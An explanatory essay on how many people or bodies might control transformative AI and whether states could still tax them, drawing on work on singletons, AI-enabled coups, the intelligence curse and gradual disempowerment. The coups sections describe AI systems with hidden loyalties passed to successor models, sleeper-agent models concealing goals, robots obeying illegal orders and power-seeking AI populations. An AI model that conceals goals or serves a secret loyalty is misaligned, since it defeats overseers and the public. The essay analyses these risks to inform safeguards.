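# How many will control transformative AI, and whether they could still be taxed

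## What it means to control advanced AI, and how states tax today

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. If people build it, whoever controls it may no longer answer to a government. Suppose five companies run nearly all the AI that produces goods and services, from software to freight, and most adults have no paid job. If a parliament votes to take half of the companies' profits and distribute the money to the public, it is unclear what would make the companies pay.

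Few people today ask whether states can tax companies, because enforcement is routine. A company that ignores its tax bill gets a penalty, then a court order, and then a bank freezes its account. People carry out each of these steps, and the company itself needs people to stay in business. Advanced AI might change both facts. People disagree about whether it would, and about whether it matters if one company controls the AI, or five, or five hundred.

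### Controllers, singletons and multipolar worlds

A controller is a person or body whose orders the most capable AI systems follow when orders conflict. Millions of people already give orders to AI systems and mostly get what they ask for, but that alone doesn't make them controllers. If a system works as its developer intended, it will usually follow the developer's rules over a user's conflicting request.

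At one extreme, a single controller has no rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

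Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean something much broader than a world dictator. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nothing else can threaten, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. It could even be a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who follow it favour each other. The people within a singleton can want very different things, as they do in a liberal democracy, and they may elect whoever runs it. Since a singleton sets taxes, it makes little sense to ask whether it would pay them, and it is more useful to ask who governs it.

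In a multipolar world, such as today's, several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Rose Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Bostrom thinks that plurality gives some protection against bad government: a state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or face an invasion, and its citizens can see better-run societies abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. But plurality also makes taxes harder to collect, because it lets companies move their profits from one country to another.

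A world with many powers could become a singleton, a world with only one, if somebody gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In a 2005 note, Bostrom calls this a "decisive lead" and imagines its holder using superior technology to stop others from catching up. The holder might choose not to dominate, so the advantage alone does not make a singleton. States could also, in principle, form a singleton without anyone having such a lead, by agreeing to a world government after some catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars.

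The debate about controllers assumes that AI systems obey them. If they do not, there are no human controllers to tax, and what people receive depends on the systems' own goals. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this problem by comparing a single superintelligent AI system that seeks power for itself with a large population of such systems. They suppose that each system has a one in ten chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system would then have a 10% chance of sharing those values, while in a large population about a tenth of the systems would share them, and people might keep some influence as part of a coalition. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population, though they grant that a long war between AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

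### Models, companies, people or states

Counting the people who control advanced AI is harder than it sounds. Suppose that ten AI models are good enough to run a large part of the economy, and that five companies own them. Alder and Birch have three models each, Cedar has two, and Dogwood and Elm have one each. Alder and Birch each have a founder who holds most of the votes. Cedar has two founders who can only act together. Dogwood's board never objects to its chief executive's decisions, and a committee of three makes the final decisions at Elm. By this count, eight people control the ten models. But Alder, Birch and Cedar have their headquarters and data centres in one country, Dogwood and Elm have theirs in another, and each government has legal authority over the companies in its country.

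So this world has ten models, five companies, eight decisive people and two states, and any of those four numbers could be a correct answer to "how many control AI?"

The right number depends on what happens in a dispute. Suppose the first government orders Alder to hand over half its profit, while Alder's founder tells the models to send the money abroad. If the models (or the staff who can switch them off) obey the government, it is the controller and the founder is more like a manager. If they obey the founder, the government had only legal authority. A company register doesn't show which would happen. Anyone who answers "two, the states" has assumed that the states would win, and whether they would is most of the tax question.

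Writers on the control of advanced AI count different things, so they can disagree about numbers while picturing the same world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems. Bostrom counts agencies at the top of the world order, whatever they consist of. Hadshar starts with organisations, and says that most of the power to earn money and get things done could end up with the few AI companies or governments that have the best systems. She then turns to individuals, because those organisations may keep replacing employees with AI until very few people hold the power that the whole organisation used to hold.

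Her own invented scenario shows how hard it can be to count who controls AI. The US government puts all American AI development under one council with nine seats, and a company called Apex secures three of them. By the end, executives at Apex and one other firm get their way on every major decision, because the council relies on AI advisers that run on Apex's systems. An observer could count one national project, nine council members, or two firms.

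A count of controllers also leaves out their relative size and how much they agree. Five companies with a fifth of the market each are unlike one company with 96% and four with 1% each. For a tax collector, five equal companies whose owners agree about everything behave much like one company. The number of future controllers is contested, but any estimate needs to specify the level at which it counts them.

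### Where the tax money comes from now

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, publishes the standard tax figures. Its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) defines a tax as a compulsory, unrequited payment to government. "Unrequited" means that what taxpayers get back is not normally in proportion to what they pay. This is why the parliament in the opening case, unlike a shop, cannot withhold goods from those who don't pay.

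Taxes in OECD countries averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest average on record, and ranged from 18.3% in Mexico to 45.2% in Denmark. The table shows each kind of tax as a percentage of total tax revenue in 2023, for the OECD average and for four quite different countries.

| Tax on | OECD average | United States | Germany | Denmark | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 23.7 | 40.0 | 26.4 | 57.2 | 23.0 |
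| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 | 38.4 | 0.2 | 22.2 |
| Consumption | 31.2 | 16.6 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Company profits | 11.9 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 28.8 |
| Property | 5.1 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Other | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

There is no row for "work" because several taxes fall on it. Social security contributions come mostly out of wages, whether the employer or the employee pays them. People pay personal income tax on wages, but also on dividends, rents, pensions and the earnings of their own businesses. The OECD (2025) separated these sources for 29 countries and found that wages were the largest in every one. Wages supplied 60 to 80% of personal income tax in 15 countries, more than that in nine and less in five. Income from capital supplied under 5% in ten countries and at most 17.9%, in Greece and Czechia.

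The OECD gives no average for the share of income tax that comes from wages, so any total for taxes on work is rough. If that share is 60 to 80% in the average country, wages and social contributions together bring in about 40 to 45% of all tax revenue. Taxes on company profits and property bring in 17%. Consumption taxes make up most of the rest, and people who live on wages pay those out of their wages too.

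Governments' reliance on taxing work has not declined recently. The OECD's (2025) press release attributed the 2024 record to labour taxes, which governments had raised to meet spending pressures. Income tax shifted slightly the other way between 2011 and 2023, as the share from wages fell in most countries and the shares from capital and self-employment rose.

More recent figures for the European Union show the same dependence on taxation. In 2025, taxes and social contributions equalled 40.7% of GDP and made up 87.9% of government revenue, according to Eurostat figures reported by the Croatian news site N1 in *Hrvatska u samom vrhu EU-a po rastu poreznih prihoda*. Social contributions were the largest part, at 14.3% of GDP. Poorer countries collect less tax and rely on a different mix of taxes. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, low-income countries raised about 13% of GDP in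 2023, compared with 31% in high-income countries, and low-income countries get over half of their tax revenue from goods and services.

Economists divide national income into a labour share, which goes to people for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets. If AI takes over most work, the labour share shrinks, and so does the revenue from taxing it. But the income that stops going to wages goes to someone else, and a government could tax it there instead. Much of it may be economic rent, meaning income above what was needed to make the activity happen, such as a monopolist's extra profit. Oil-rich Norway already raises more from taxing company profits than from any other tax in the table.

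But profits are a less stable source of revenue than wages. Company taxes brought in 11.3% of OECD revenue in 2007 and 9.0% in 2010, after the financial crisis. Norway's company tax revenue fell by 2.2% of GDP in 2024. A government that relied on only five companies for its revenue would also face taxpayers who could each afford very good lawyers to contest their tax bills.

### Why even a dictator needs people

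A ruler who wants to tax a province needs clerks to keep the register, collectors to gather the tax, soldiers to protect the collectors, and other soldiers to watch those soldiers. He also needs a population that produces something worth taxing. Any of these people can refuse or work slowly, and some will steal. He can force most of them to comply by threatening them, but he needs willing people to carry out the threats.

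In a passage from "On Violence" that Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) reproduces, Hannah Arendt argues that no government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a totalitarian ruler whose main instrument is torture needs secret police and informers. The one exception she allows is robot soldiers, which did not yet exist but might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased."

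A group's leverage is whatever it can withhold or threaten, such as work, taxes, votes or force, to make the powerful take account of it. Many groups besides armies have leverage. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run. Anyone who leads an undertaking of that size has to persuade many other people that it is at least acceptable.

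Rulers' need for human cooperation does not produce democracy by itself. By Hadshar's count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The number of people who must cooperate can also be quite small. Hadshar mentions cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it. The need for cooperation limits how badly a ruler can treat everyone at once, but in many places that limit has been weak. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, clerks and workers, even that limit might disappear.

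### How a tax claim fails

Back to the parliament and its five companies. The public's claim on the profits can fail by seizure, by refusal or by erosion.

Seizure means that someone captures the state, as a junta does in a coup. Taxes may continue afterwards, and may even go up, but the public no longer decides who pays or where the money goes. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes state power by using AI in place of human supporters.

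Refusal means openly defying the state without overthrowing it. Suppose a café owner writes to the tax office that she will not pay, and goes on selling coffee. She loses because she cannot stop the bailiffs. To succeed, a company would need to keep its property and computers out of reach of the police, or the state would have to need the company so badly that it dared not send them.

Erosion is less visible than open defiance and usually legal, but it also reduces the tax a state collects. For example, a plumber who owns a firm pays herself in dividends because her country taxes them more lightly than a salary. The OECD notes that owners of closely held businesses tend to have this kind of freedom over how they receive their income. A large company can book its profits in a foreign subsidiary, or lobby until it gets a lower rate or an exception in the law.

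Hadshar similarly distinguishes power grabs, in which people use AI to take over existing institutions, from economic forces, which might make some actors so rich that they can easily influence institutions or bypass them. She also thinks that great wealth buys political influence, which makes a later power grab easier. If a parliament lets its tax on the five companies erode for ten years, it may then find the companies much harder to stand up to.

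## The view that one small group will decide everything

Some researchers doubt that the parliament and the five companies would stay at odds for long. A president might take command of the companies' AI, or one company might outgrow its rivals and then the state. In both cases a handful of people, perhaps one, would give all the orders, and nobody else could make them pay for anything.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for taking this possibility seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). They call the risk "alarmingly high" but think precautions could make it very low. They are writing about AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. It beats top human experts at strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and it can run robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

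### How a leader could manage without supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that could end a ruler's dependence on clerks, tax collectors and soldiers.

The simplest way for a small group to take control is for the leader of an institution to replace its staff with AI systems that obey only him. A president who did this to the tax office could order yearly audits of his opponents and none of his friends, and no inspector would resign or tell a journalist. The stakes are higher in an army, because robot soldiers need not share people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders, which Forethought regards as a crucial check on power throughout history.

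This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of the report's invented scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may well carry it out. Better instructions would be hard to write, because a head of state has legitimate authority over an army, and in a constitutional crisis the head of state and the courts may disagree about what the law is.

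AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to work for a ministry or an army while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, because AI systems may come to build their own successors. A hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation to the next and end up in military systems that the executive never touched. Researchers have already built demonstrations, known as sleeper agents, in which a model conceals its goal until it can act on it. Forethought concedes that such deception was still crude in 2025 and that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system would have been very difficult. It expects this to get easier if AI takes over AI development and few people remain to watch.

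The third development is exclusive access, in which a few people can use much stronger AI than everybody else. It doesn't require any AI in the army or the ministries. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading projects, and a government might merge the remaining ones for security. A company might also keep its most dangerous capabilities from the public, and then from most of its staff, while the chief executive insists on full access. Once AI does the research, fewer researchers need access. With exclusive access, one person might command more expert labour than any government has today. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if the system used computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

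A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could get excellent advice on how to win approval for AI staff loyal to him. Openly loyal systems inside a company could build secret loyalties into their successors. The dangers are therefore worse together than they seem when listed separately.

### Why an established democracy is not exempt

Forethought thinks an attempt to seize power would most likely come from the head of an AI project, a head of state or a senior military official. This could happen even in a democracy. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots replace soldiers, that protection disappears unless someone deliberately builds it into the robots.

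In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why soldiers' expectations matter so much in a coup. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to end up on the winning side and avoid a bloodbath. The coup succeeds once most of them believe that the others have accepted it, so a small part of an army can prevail over a larger part that dislikes the coup. Davidson suggests that with an automated army, it might be enough for a tenth of the systems to obey the plotter while the rest did nothing.

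Elected leaders can also dismantle a democracy from within, by packing the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. A leader who does this needs many helpers and has to offer them an ideology or at least an excuse, which AI staff would not need. Davidson also mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. It could not run the country without the people who were unhappy with it, but a government with capable enough AI might replace them.

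He worries even more about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders start from a much stronger position. There, AI might only make an existing concentration of power permanent.

### From five companies to ten minds

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reaches a similar conclusion by counting AI systems. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that bigger data centres and training runs produce better models. Unless governments coordinate to spread the technology out, he expects one to five companies to own nearly all of the computing power that matters. Each would run something like a million copies of its best one to three models.

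Multiplying these figures gives between one and fifteen distinct models, and Kokotajlo speaks of about ten "minds". If these minds are superintelligent, meaning far better than people at practically everything, they would get to decide almost everything. They would direct armies of robots and determine what people read on their phones, according to their own values.

When working out who has power, it makes sense to count a million copies of a model as one mind. The copies have the same training, so in a serious dispute they would probably all follow the same developer's rules, even if one spends the day on a shoe shop's accounts while another designs a bridge.

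Ten minds could have more or fewer than ten controllers, though. Kokotajlo guesses that if people learn to set a model's values exactly, the company's chief executive will choose them, which would leave somewhere between one and a hundred people in charge. Five chief executives might also spend much of their time blocking one another. His count is a good argument that few people will have control, but for one group to decide everything, it would have to prevail over the rest. One company might pull far ahead of the others, or a government might take control of all five. Davidson and his co-authors try to describe these events.

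### A president who takes the companies, or a company that takes the state

The two kinds of takeover would face quite different obstacles.

A president can argue openly that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do, and that security requires the leading AI companies to work under his direction. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a robot army under one man's unchecked command would plainly go against the intention of the US Constitution. But the Constitution was written without robot armies in mind, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one. The president would need to win a political fight over who commands the machines, in full view of anyone who might oppose him, but he would not need secrecy or a brilliant strategy.

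A company starts with the strongest AI but has no right to command an army, so it would have to make its systems' loyalty secret, which is technically much harder. Somebody might discover the loyalty years later with a new test, and the company might not know until late in the process whether it could avoid detection. Military tanks and aircraft would be steered by hundreds of specialised systems rather than one general-purpose model, and contractors and officers who already worry about foreign spies would check them. Davidson thinks a company might be unable to keep hidden control over anything so complicated.

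He knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products. Such firms have lacked soldiers to use the weapons, and each has been one supplier among several. AI could remove both limits if robots do the fighting and one company's AI designs all of them.

A company could also take power without infiltrating the army. Forethought imagines an AI company that grows until it owns a vast number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive uses them to make weapons and overthrows the government. In the terms used for failed tax claims, refusal turns into seizure. A large enough tax bill could provoke the same response as the attempted breakup, which is a reason to establish the tax well before the company owns the factories.

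The president's path has fewer steps that could go wrong than the company's. Davidson sees considerations on both sides, since a president would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get the kind of access a company has from the start. But a president can fail in public and try again the next year, which a company probably couldn't do after being caught with a secret loyalty in its models.

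### What would be left of taxes and savings

A tax claim has to be held by someone other than the taxpayer. After either kind of takeover, the same few people would set the tax, owe it and command whoever collects it. They might still choose to redistribute wealth, but no one could make them do it, and they could stop whenever they liked.

The rulers could still tax small firms, landowners and anyone else outside the group. A president who had captured the five companies might collect more from them than any parliament ever did, though he would not necessarily spend it generously.

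In a democratic singleton, by contrast, the public would still have a say. A group that seized one country would still face claims from foreign governments. But Forethought fears that if very rapid progress gave one country dominance over all the others, the leaders of a coup there could effectively control the rest of the world.

Private savings might not protect people either. Someone who expects AI to take her job may plan to save money now and live on it later. Kokotajlo thinks this is a poor strategy. He doesn't claim that money will disappear, but the economy might run more on commands than on prices. The people who control the AI might also redistribute wealth, to make society more equal or to reward people the leaders favor. A war over AI might also break out in the meantime.

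Even if savings kept their full value, Kokotajlo expects each extra dollar to matter less. He imagines planets selling for the price of a house today, and asks what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Anyone trying to influence society with their money would be competing with nearly everyone else's savings, which he puts at around a hundred trillion dollars. By his rough guess, only billions go towards influencing how people develop AI today.

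There are decent objections to this, though they are strongest in a world with several independent powers. Those powers would still need prices to judge what is scarce when they trade, so money should remain useful. If change comes gradually, owners may keep what they have. And if money could buy more years of life, someone who already owned half the planet might still value the other half highly. But under a single group that answers to nobody, a bank balance is worth whatever the group chooses to honour, so a saver is hardly safer than a person who relies on benefits.

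A successful tax could make a takeover easier. Governments funded by oil or other natural resources rather than by their citizens' taxes tend to become less accountable, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Forethought suggests that revenue from AI projects could have the same effect. If the parliament obtained half of the five companies' profits, the government's budget would no longer depend on citizens having jobs or doing well. A head of state would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered, and citizens would be less able to resist him.

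Norway shows that plentiful oil does not have to ruin a democracy. But personal income taxes, social security contributions and consumption taxes supply over two thirds of Norway's tax revenue. Its government needs working citizens, so Norway is a poor test of what happens when a government does not need them.

### Rivals, insiders and governments that see it coming

The argument for one small group depends on nobody stopping it in time. Other companies would be an obvious obstacle. Davidson grants in the AXRP interview that it would be much less clear that a company could pull off a coup if half the army ran on a competitor's AI. Companies of similar strength could also have their AI systems monitor one another. Forethought agrees that a single project with no equals would be considerably more dangerous than several.

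But a lead that looks small may grow. AI companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could become an enormous gap. The leader could widen it further by buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors. The argument that a company could take over depends heavily on whether leads grow like this, which is an empirical question.

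Competition between companies protects much less against a president. If he has authority over all five, he can demand that every company's systems obey him. An army that buys its AI from several firms is safer from a secret loyalty built into any one firm's systems, but it is not protected from a rule that all the robots must obey the president.

Engineers, officers and civil servants inside these institutions would have to build and approve the systems that replace them, so the leader would still need their cooperation for some time. In the scenarios in Forethought's report, they lose this leverage in small steps. Engineers ask for ethical limits and lose the argument because managers say the limits would harm productivity. Officials resign in protest, the president replaces them with AI, and the courts reluctantly allow it. Each step is believable, but the scenarios are invented, so they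 aren't evidence of how often real engineers and judges would give way. Much depends on whether people recognise the danger while refusing can still hinder the leader.

A government that expects a coup could probably stop a company more easily than it could stop its own head of state. It can inspect a company, vet its products and buy from another supplier, though its inspectors may have weaker AI than the company does. If the head of state is planning the coup, the warning has to reach a legislature or court that still has some power over him.

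Forethought therefore recommends spreading knowledge and control. Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and security rules should apply to chief executives as well as junior staff. Legislators from all major parties should know what the strongest systems can do. No single person should command enough military AI to take over a country. Governments should avoid merging AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Forethought admits that this last choice is difficult, because one project could take more care over safety and might be harder to steal from.

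A leader who wants power could try to remove all of these safeguards, but the authors have several replies. He could not remove some of them alone, since a government, for instance, can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. He will also struggle to find an excuse for dropping a safeguard that barely slows anyone's work. Many people who would take power if given an easy opportunity would never work for years to get it, so removing those opportunities may be enough to stop them. And as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, everyone has a reason to make it hard.

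The point about easy opportunities is the most persuasive of these, because it doesn't require anyone powerful to behave well under temptation. The appeal to shared uncertainty will weaken with time, because once people can guess which president or company will come out ahead, the favourites will have less reason to agree to anything.

### The argument in 2026

Kokotajlo restated his worry in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded in late July. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, which let a president threaten foreign enemies but are of little use in domestic politics. Superintelligent AI would be useful for both, so he sees a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy. He still describes the danger as giant armies of AI "controlled by a few CEOs, or maybe one president".

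His preferred remedy has changed somewhat. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he hoped for a world where a few AI models remained dominant but everyone could vote on the models' values. The vote might give every person certain rights and a share of the profits. This would require the models to keep the values people voted for even if the companies that trained them changed their minds.

In 2026 his group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. AI companies have to publish their research, and firms in many countries catch up with the leaders. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports the rest in comfort. Kokotajlo credits this partly to the dividend and partly to the earlier steps, which had kept any company from using large numbers of AIs to manipulate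 elections. Rodriguez and Cox report that he and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5 to 20%.

Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview that power might become extremely concentrated without any coup. Laws, elections and the right to strike could survive on paper but gradually lose much of their effect on an elite that no longer needed human workers. In the version that 80,000 Hours published, Americans keep voting, and the candidate who offers them the best material benefits wins. They are getting rich and see little to complain about, while a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Voters in such a country might even raise their own payments at each election, but they would have nothing to threaten the oligarchs with if the payments stopped.

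## The view that several controllers would neglect the public too

Some writers think the number of people who control AI matters less than whether any of them still need the public, because voters who can't threaten oligarchs are no better off with fifty of them than with one. Companies pay wages and governments build schools partly because they get useful work in return. If AI does that work instead, five rival controllers might neglect people as much as one would.

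### What people lose when money can buy any kind of work

L Rudolf L argued for this view in a December 2024 essay, *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*. A revised version became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which can do roughly any mental work that a person can. The essay also assumes that machines can do nearly all physical work.

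Capital, in the essay, means factories, data centres and software, and the money that buys them. Today the owners of capital can easily buy a factory but have trouble hiring talented people. Samuel Langley had plenty of funding for his flying machine, but the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat him. Gifted people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about a salary. AI systems that do research would not pose these problems, because anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a copy of the best one and set it to almost any task. Money would then buy results more reliably than ever, and people who started without money would lose their usual way of gaining influence.

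Governments would have less reason to listen to people, too. Today a government has to deal with striking railway workers, and people can argue for a new college on the grounds that it will make the country stronger in ten years. L Rudolf L thinks states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries for several reasons. Moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, countries became rich enough to help the poor, and competing states needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. AI would make countries richer still, but it would remove the need for workers, and he thinks people underrate how much depended on that need. He expects indifference more than exploitation, because feudal lords gained by taking as much from their peasants as they could without killing them, while after AI nobody would gain much by taking from people who produce nothing.

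L Rudolf L later explained that his essay was mainly about power. He was worried about what happens to people in general when institutions can become powerful without them, and was not advising anyone to save. Many readers had thought the essay was about private wealth, and he said he had probably misled them by opening with a remark about money. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander took it to predict permanent inequality, because everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser, so every fortune would grow at the same rate and the rich would stay ahead.

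He even grants that material comfort could be cheap. He estimates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 once the billionaires' wealth had doubled 16 times. This would not take long if the economy doubled every few months. But the recipients would have no way to make the billionaires keep their word.

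L Rudolf L expects states to remain the most powerful institutions, but he thinks the argument applies equally to companies, since either could run on data centres instead of people's work. The number of controllers therefore matters little in his account, because a machinist gains nothing from there being five companies instead of one if none of them needs her work.

### Why rivals might spend less on the public than a single ruler

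A singleton could pay generous pensions without falling behind anyone. In a multipolar world, a controller that pays pensions has less to spend on chips, and its rivals may be less generous. L Rudolf L thinks the equilibrium, where no controller could gain by changing course alone, is for all of them to put everything into AI competition and nothing into welfare. *The Intelligence Curse* similarly argues that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that didn't.

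Bostrom's case for plurality was that a badly run state loses people and its competitors overtake it. This pressure protects people only while they are useful. Once they aren't, competitors might overtake a state because it looks after them.

L Rudolf L thinks this outcome is far from certain. He argues that rivals can cooperate for a long time, citing Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons*, which describes communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries without ruining them. He also thinks a tiny share of an AI economy's resources might be enough for people to live well.

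Giving the public a fixed amount slows a state's growth much less in the long run than giving it a fixed share of income. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and each economy grows by 30% a year if the state reinvests everything, and by proportionally less if it reinvests less. The first state reinvests everything. The second gives its citizens 10% of national income in the first year and the same real amount every year after that. Its economy never becomes more than 10% smaller than its rival's, because the payment soon becomes a negligible part of its income. But if the second state pays out 10% of its income every year, its economy grows by only 27% a year, and after fifty years it is less than a third the size of its rival's.

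Competing controllers might therefore be able to give the public a decent fixed income, but not a constant share of the growing wealth unless they agreed to share at similar rates. Such an agreement would be harder to keep than a fishing agreement between villagers, who still have to live beside their neighbours and trade with them after cheating. A controller that could make nearly everything at home would have less to lose by cheating, though it would still have to worry about its rivals' weapons.

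So if growth is fast, competition alone probably wouldn't reduce welfare to nothing. But someone would still have to want to pay for it, even if it were very cheap, and L Rudolf L doubts that goodwill would last long without an incentive.

### How a government could drift into living off AI

The phrase "intelligence curse" refers to this loss of incentive. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that states and companies care about people because people bring in money or affect who stays in power. For example, Silicon Valley companies have done their programmers' laundry, which helped stop the programmers from leaving for a competitor.

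Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would probably want a human teacher for their children. But the book argues that a government that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to fund schools, and that parents without wages can't pay teachers themselves.

The book suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Company taxes are still a small part of revenue in the average OECD country, but oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If ordinary countries start to rely on AI companies the way these two rely on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun. But revenue figures can only show that a government no longer depends much on its citizens' wages, not how it will treat them. Norway, for example, treats its citizens very well despite its oil revenue.

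*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how a state could reach this point without a coup, and without anyone intending it. As AI replaces workers, states come to live off revenue from AI and stop needing their citizens. For example, a finance minister might be able to afford either a power line for a data centre or a new nursing college. The data centre would bring in more tax and the hospitals would already be buying robots, so she would choose the power line. Her successors would face similar choices every year, and each sensible decision would move a little more money away from people.

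She still has to win elections, however, and voters can dismiss a government even if they bring in no revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* itself lists voting as one reason the powerful care about people. L Rudolf L calls democracy the best thing in the public's favour, although he notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more optimistic and replies that democracy does not depend on labour's share of income. They disagree about whether voting gives people any power when they have nothing else to bargain with.

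### Rich households with nothing to buy

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the argument further than Drago and Laine do. He explores what he calls a tail risk, a catastrophic outcome that may be unlikely, and gives no probability for it.

Part of Carvalho's story depends on there being few controllers. In it, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary regulation to keep ahead of foreign rivals, and the companies absorb much of the economy. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls and more of them need benefits. Governments therefore have to strike a deal with the companies to tax profits and capital instead, and the companies gain a say over what governments fund. This part of the story becomes less likely if anyone can build advanced AI cheaply. He thought that possibility had become much more likely in January 2025, when the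 Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model trained at low cost.

But Carvalho thinks democratic institutions could break down whether or not a few companies dominate the market. A feudal lord was cruel by modern standards, but he needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and custom gave him obligations to the people on his estate. The owner of enough robots would need none of these workers. Carvalho expects elites to lose their material interest in other people's health and education, and he thinks their sympathy would weaken if they rarely met anyone outside their own circle.

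He gives an example in which the tax disappears as well. A family owns a car factory, sells the cars, and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners. The state collects corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. Then the family converts the factory to make robots, and the robots grow the food, sew the clothes and tend the garden on the family's own land. Since the family no longer sells, hires or buys, there are no transactions to tax. In a country with ten thousand such families, the treasury could be empty even if no company had a monopoly.

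The example goes too far, though. The family still owns land and a factory, and a government can tax property whether or not anyone sells anything. The robots also need advanced chips, which a family can't make in a converted car plant. Carvalho notes that a single company in Taiwan made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that only one company, in the Netherlands, made the equipment to print them. As long as production remains this specialised, even very rich households will have to trade, and governments can tax that trade. He is more convincing about the household's motives. A family that no longer needs educated workers or healthy customers has less reason to accept taxes that pay for schools and hospitals.

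His remedies also suit some of these dangers better than others. He regards competition policy as the critical economic measure, but breaking up a large AI company would not make anyone need human workers again. He also proposes choosing some legislators by lot from the whole population, which would at least give ordinary people a place in government that did not depend on their usefulness.

### Why elites once extended the vote

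Carvalho's pessimism rests partly on a theory that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson published in 2000. They argued that fear of revolution led European elites of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

Elites could have tried to end the unrest with a smaller concession than the vote, such as poor relief. But if workers riot in a year of hunger and their rulers promise relief, the workers know the rulers can break that promise once the crisis has passed and the crowds have gone home. The vote is more convincing because it lets workers set taxes even in years when nobody is rioting. According to the theory, elites gave up some control over future taxes because a temporary concession would not have ended the threat.

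If this is right, AI could weaken the public's position, because strikes would do little harm to an automated economy, and robots and surveillance could make a revolt much less likely to succeed. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these have some success in quelling it. They studied a state that was already authoritarian, so their findings don't show that a democracy would do the same. But the findings do suggest that rulers can reduce the threat of revolt with technology much weaker than the AI in these arguments.

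The theory explains why people gained the vote, but not how they might lose it. The public in a democracy already has the vote, so someone would have to abolish it or make it meaningless. Officials and judges who believe in elections could resist, at least while the state still employs them. An elite that no longer fears a revolt might not bother to attack a right that costs it little, though it would have more reason to if voters demanded half of its profits.

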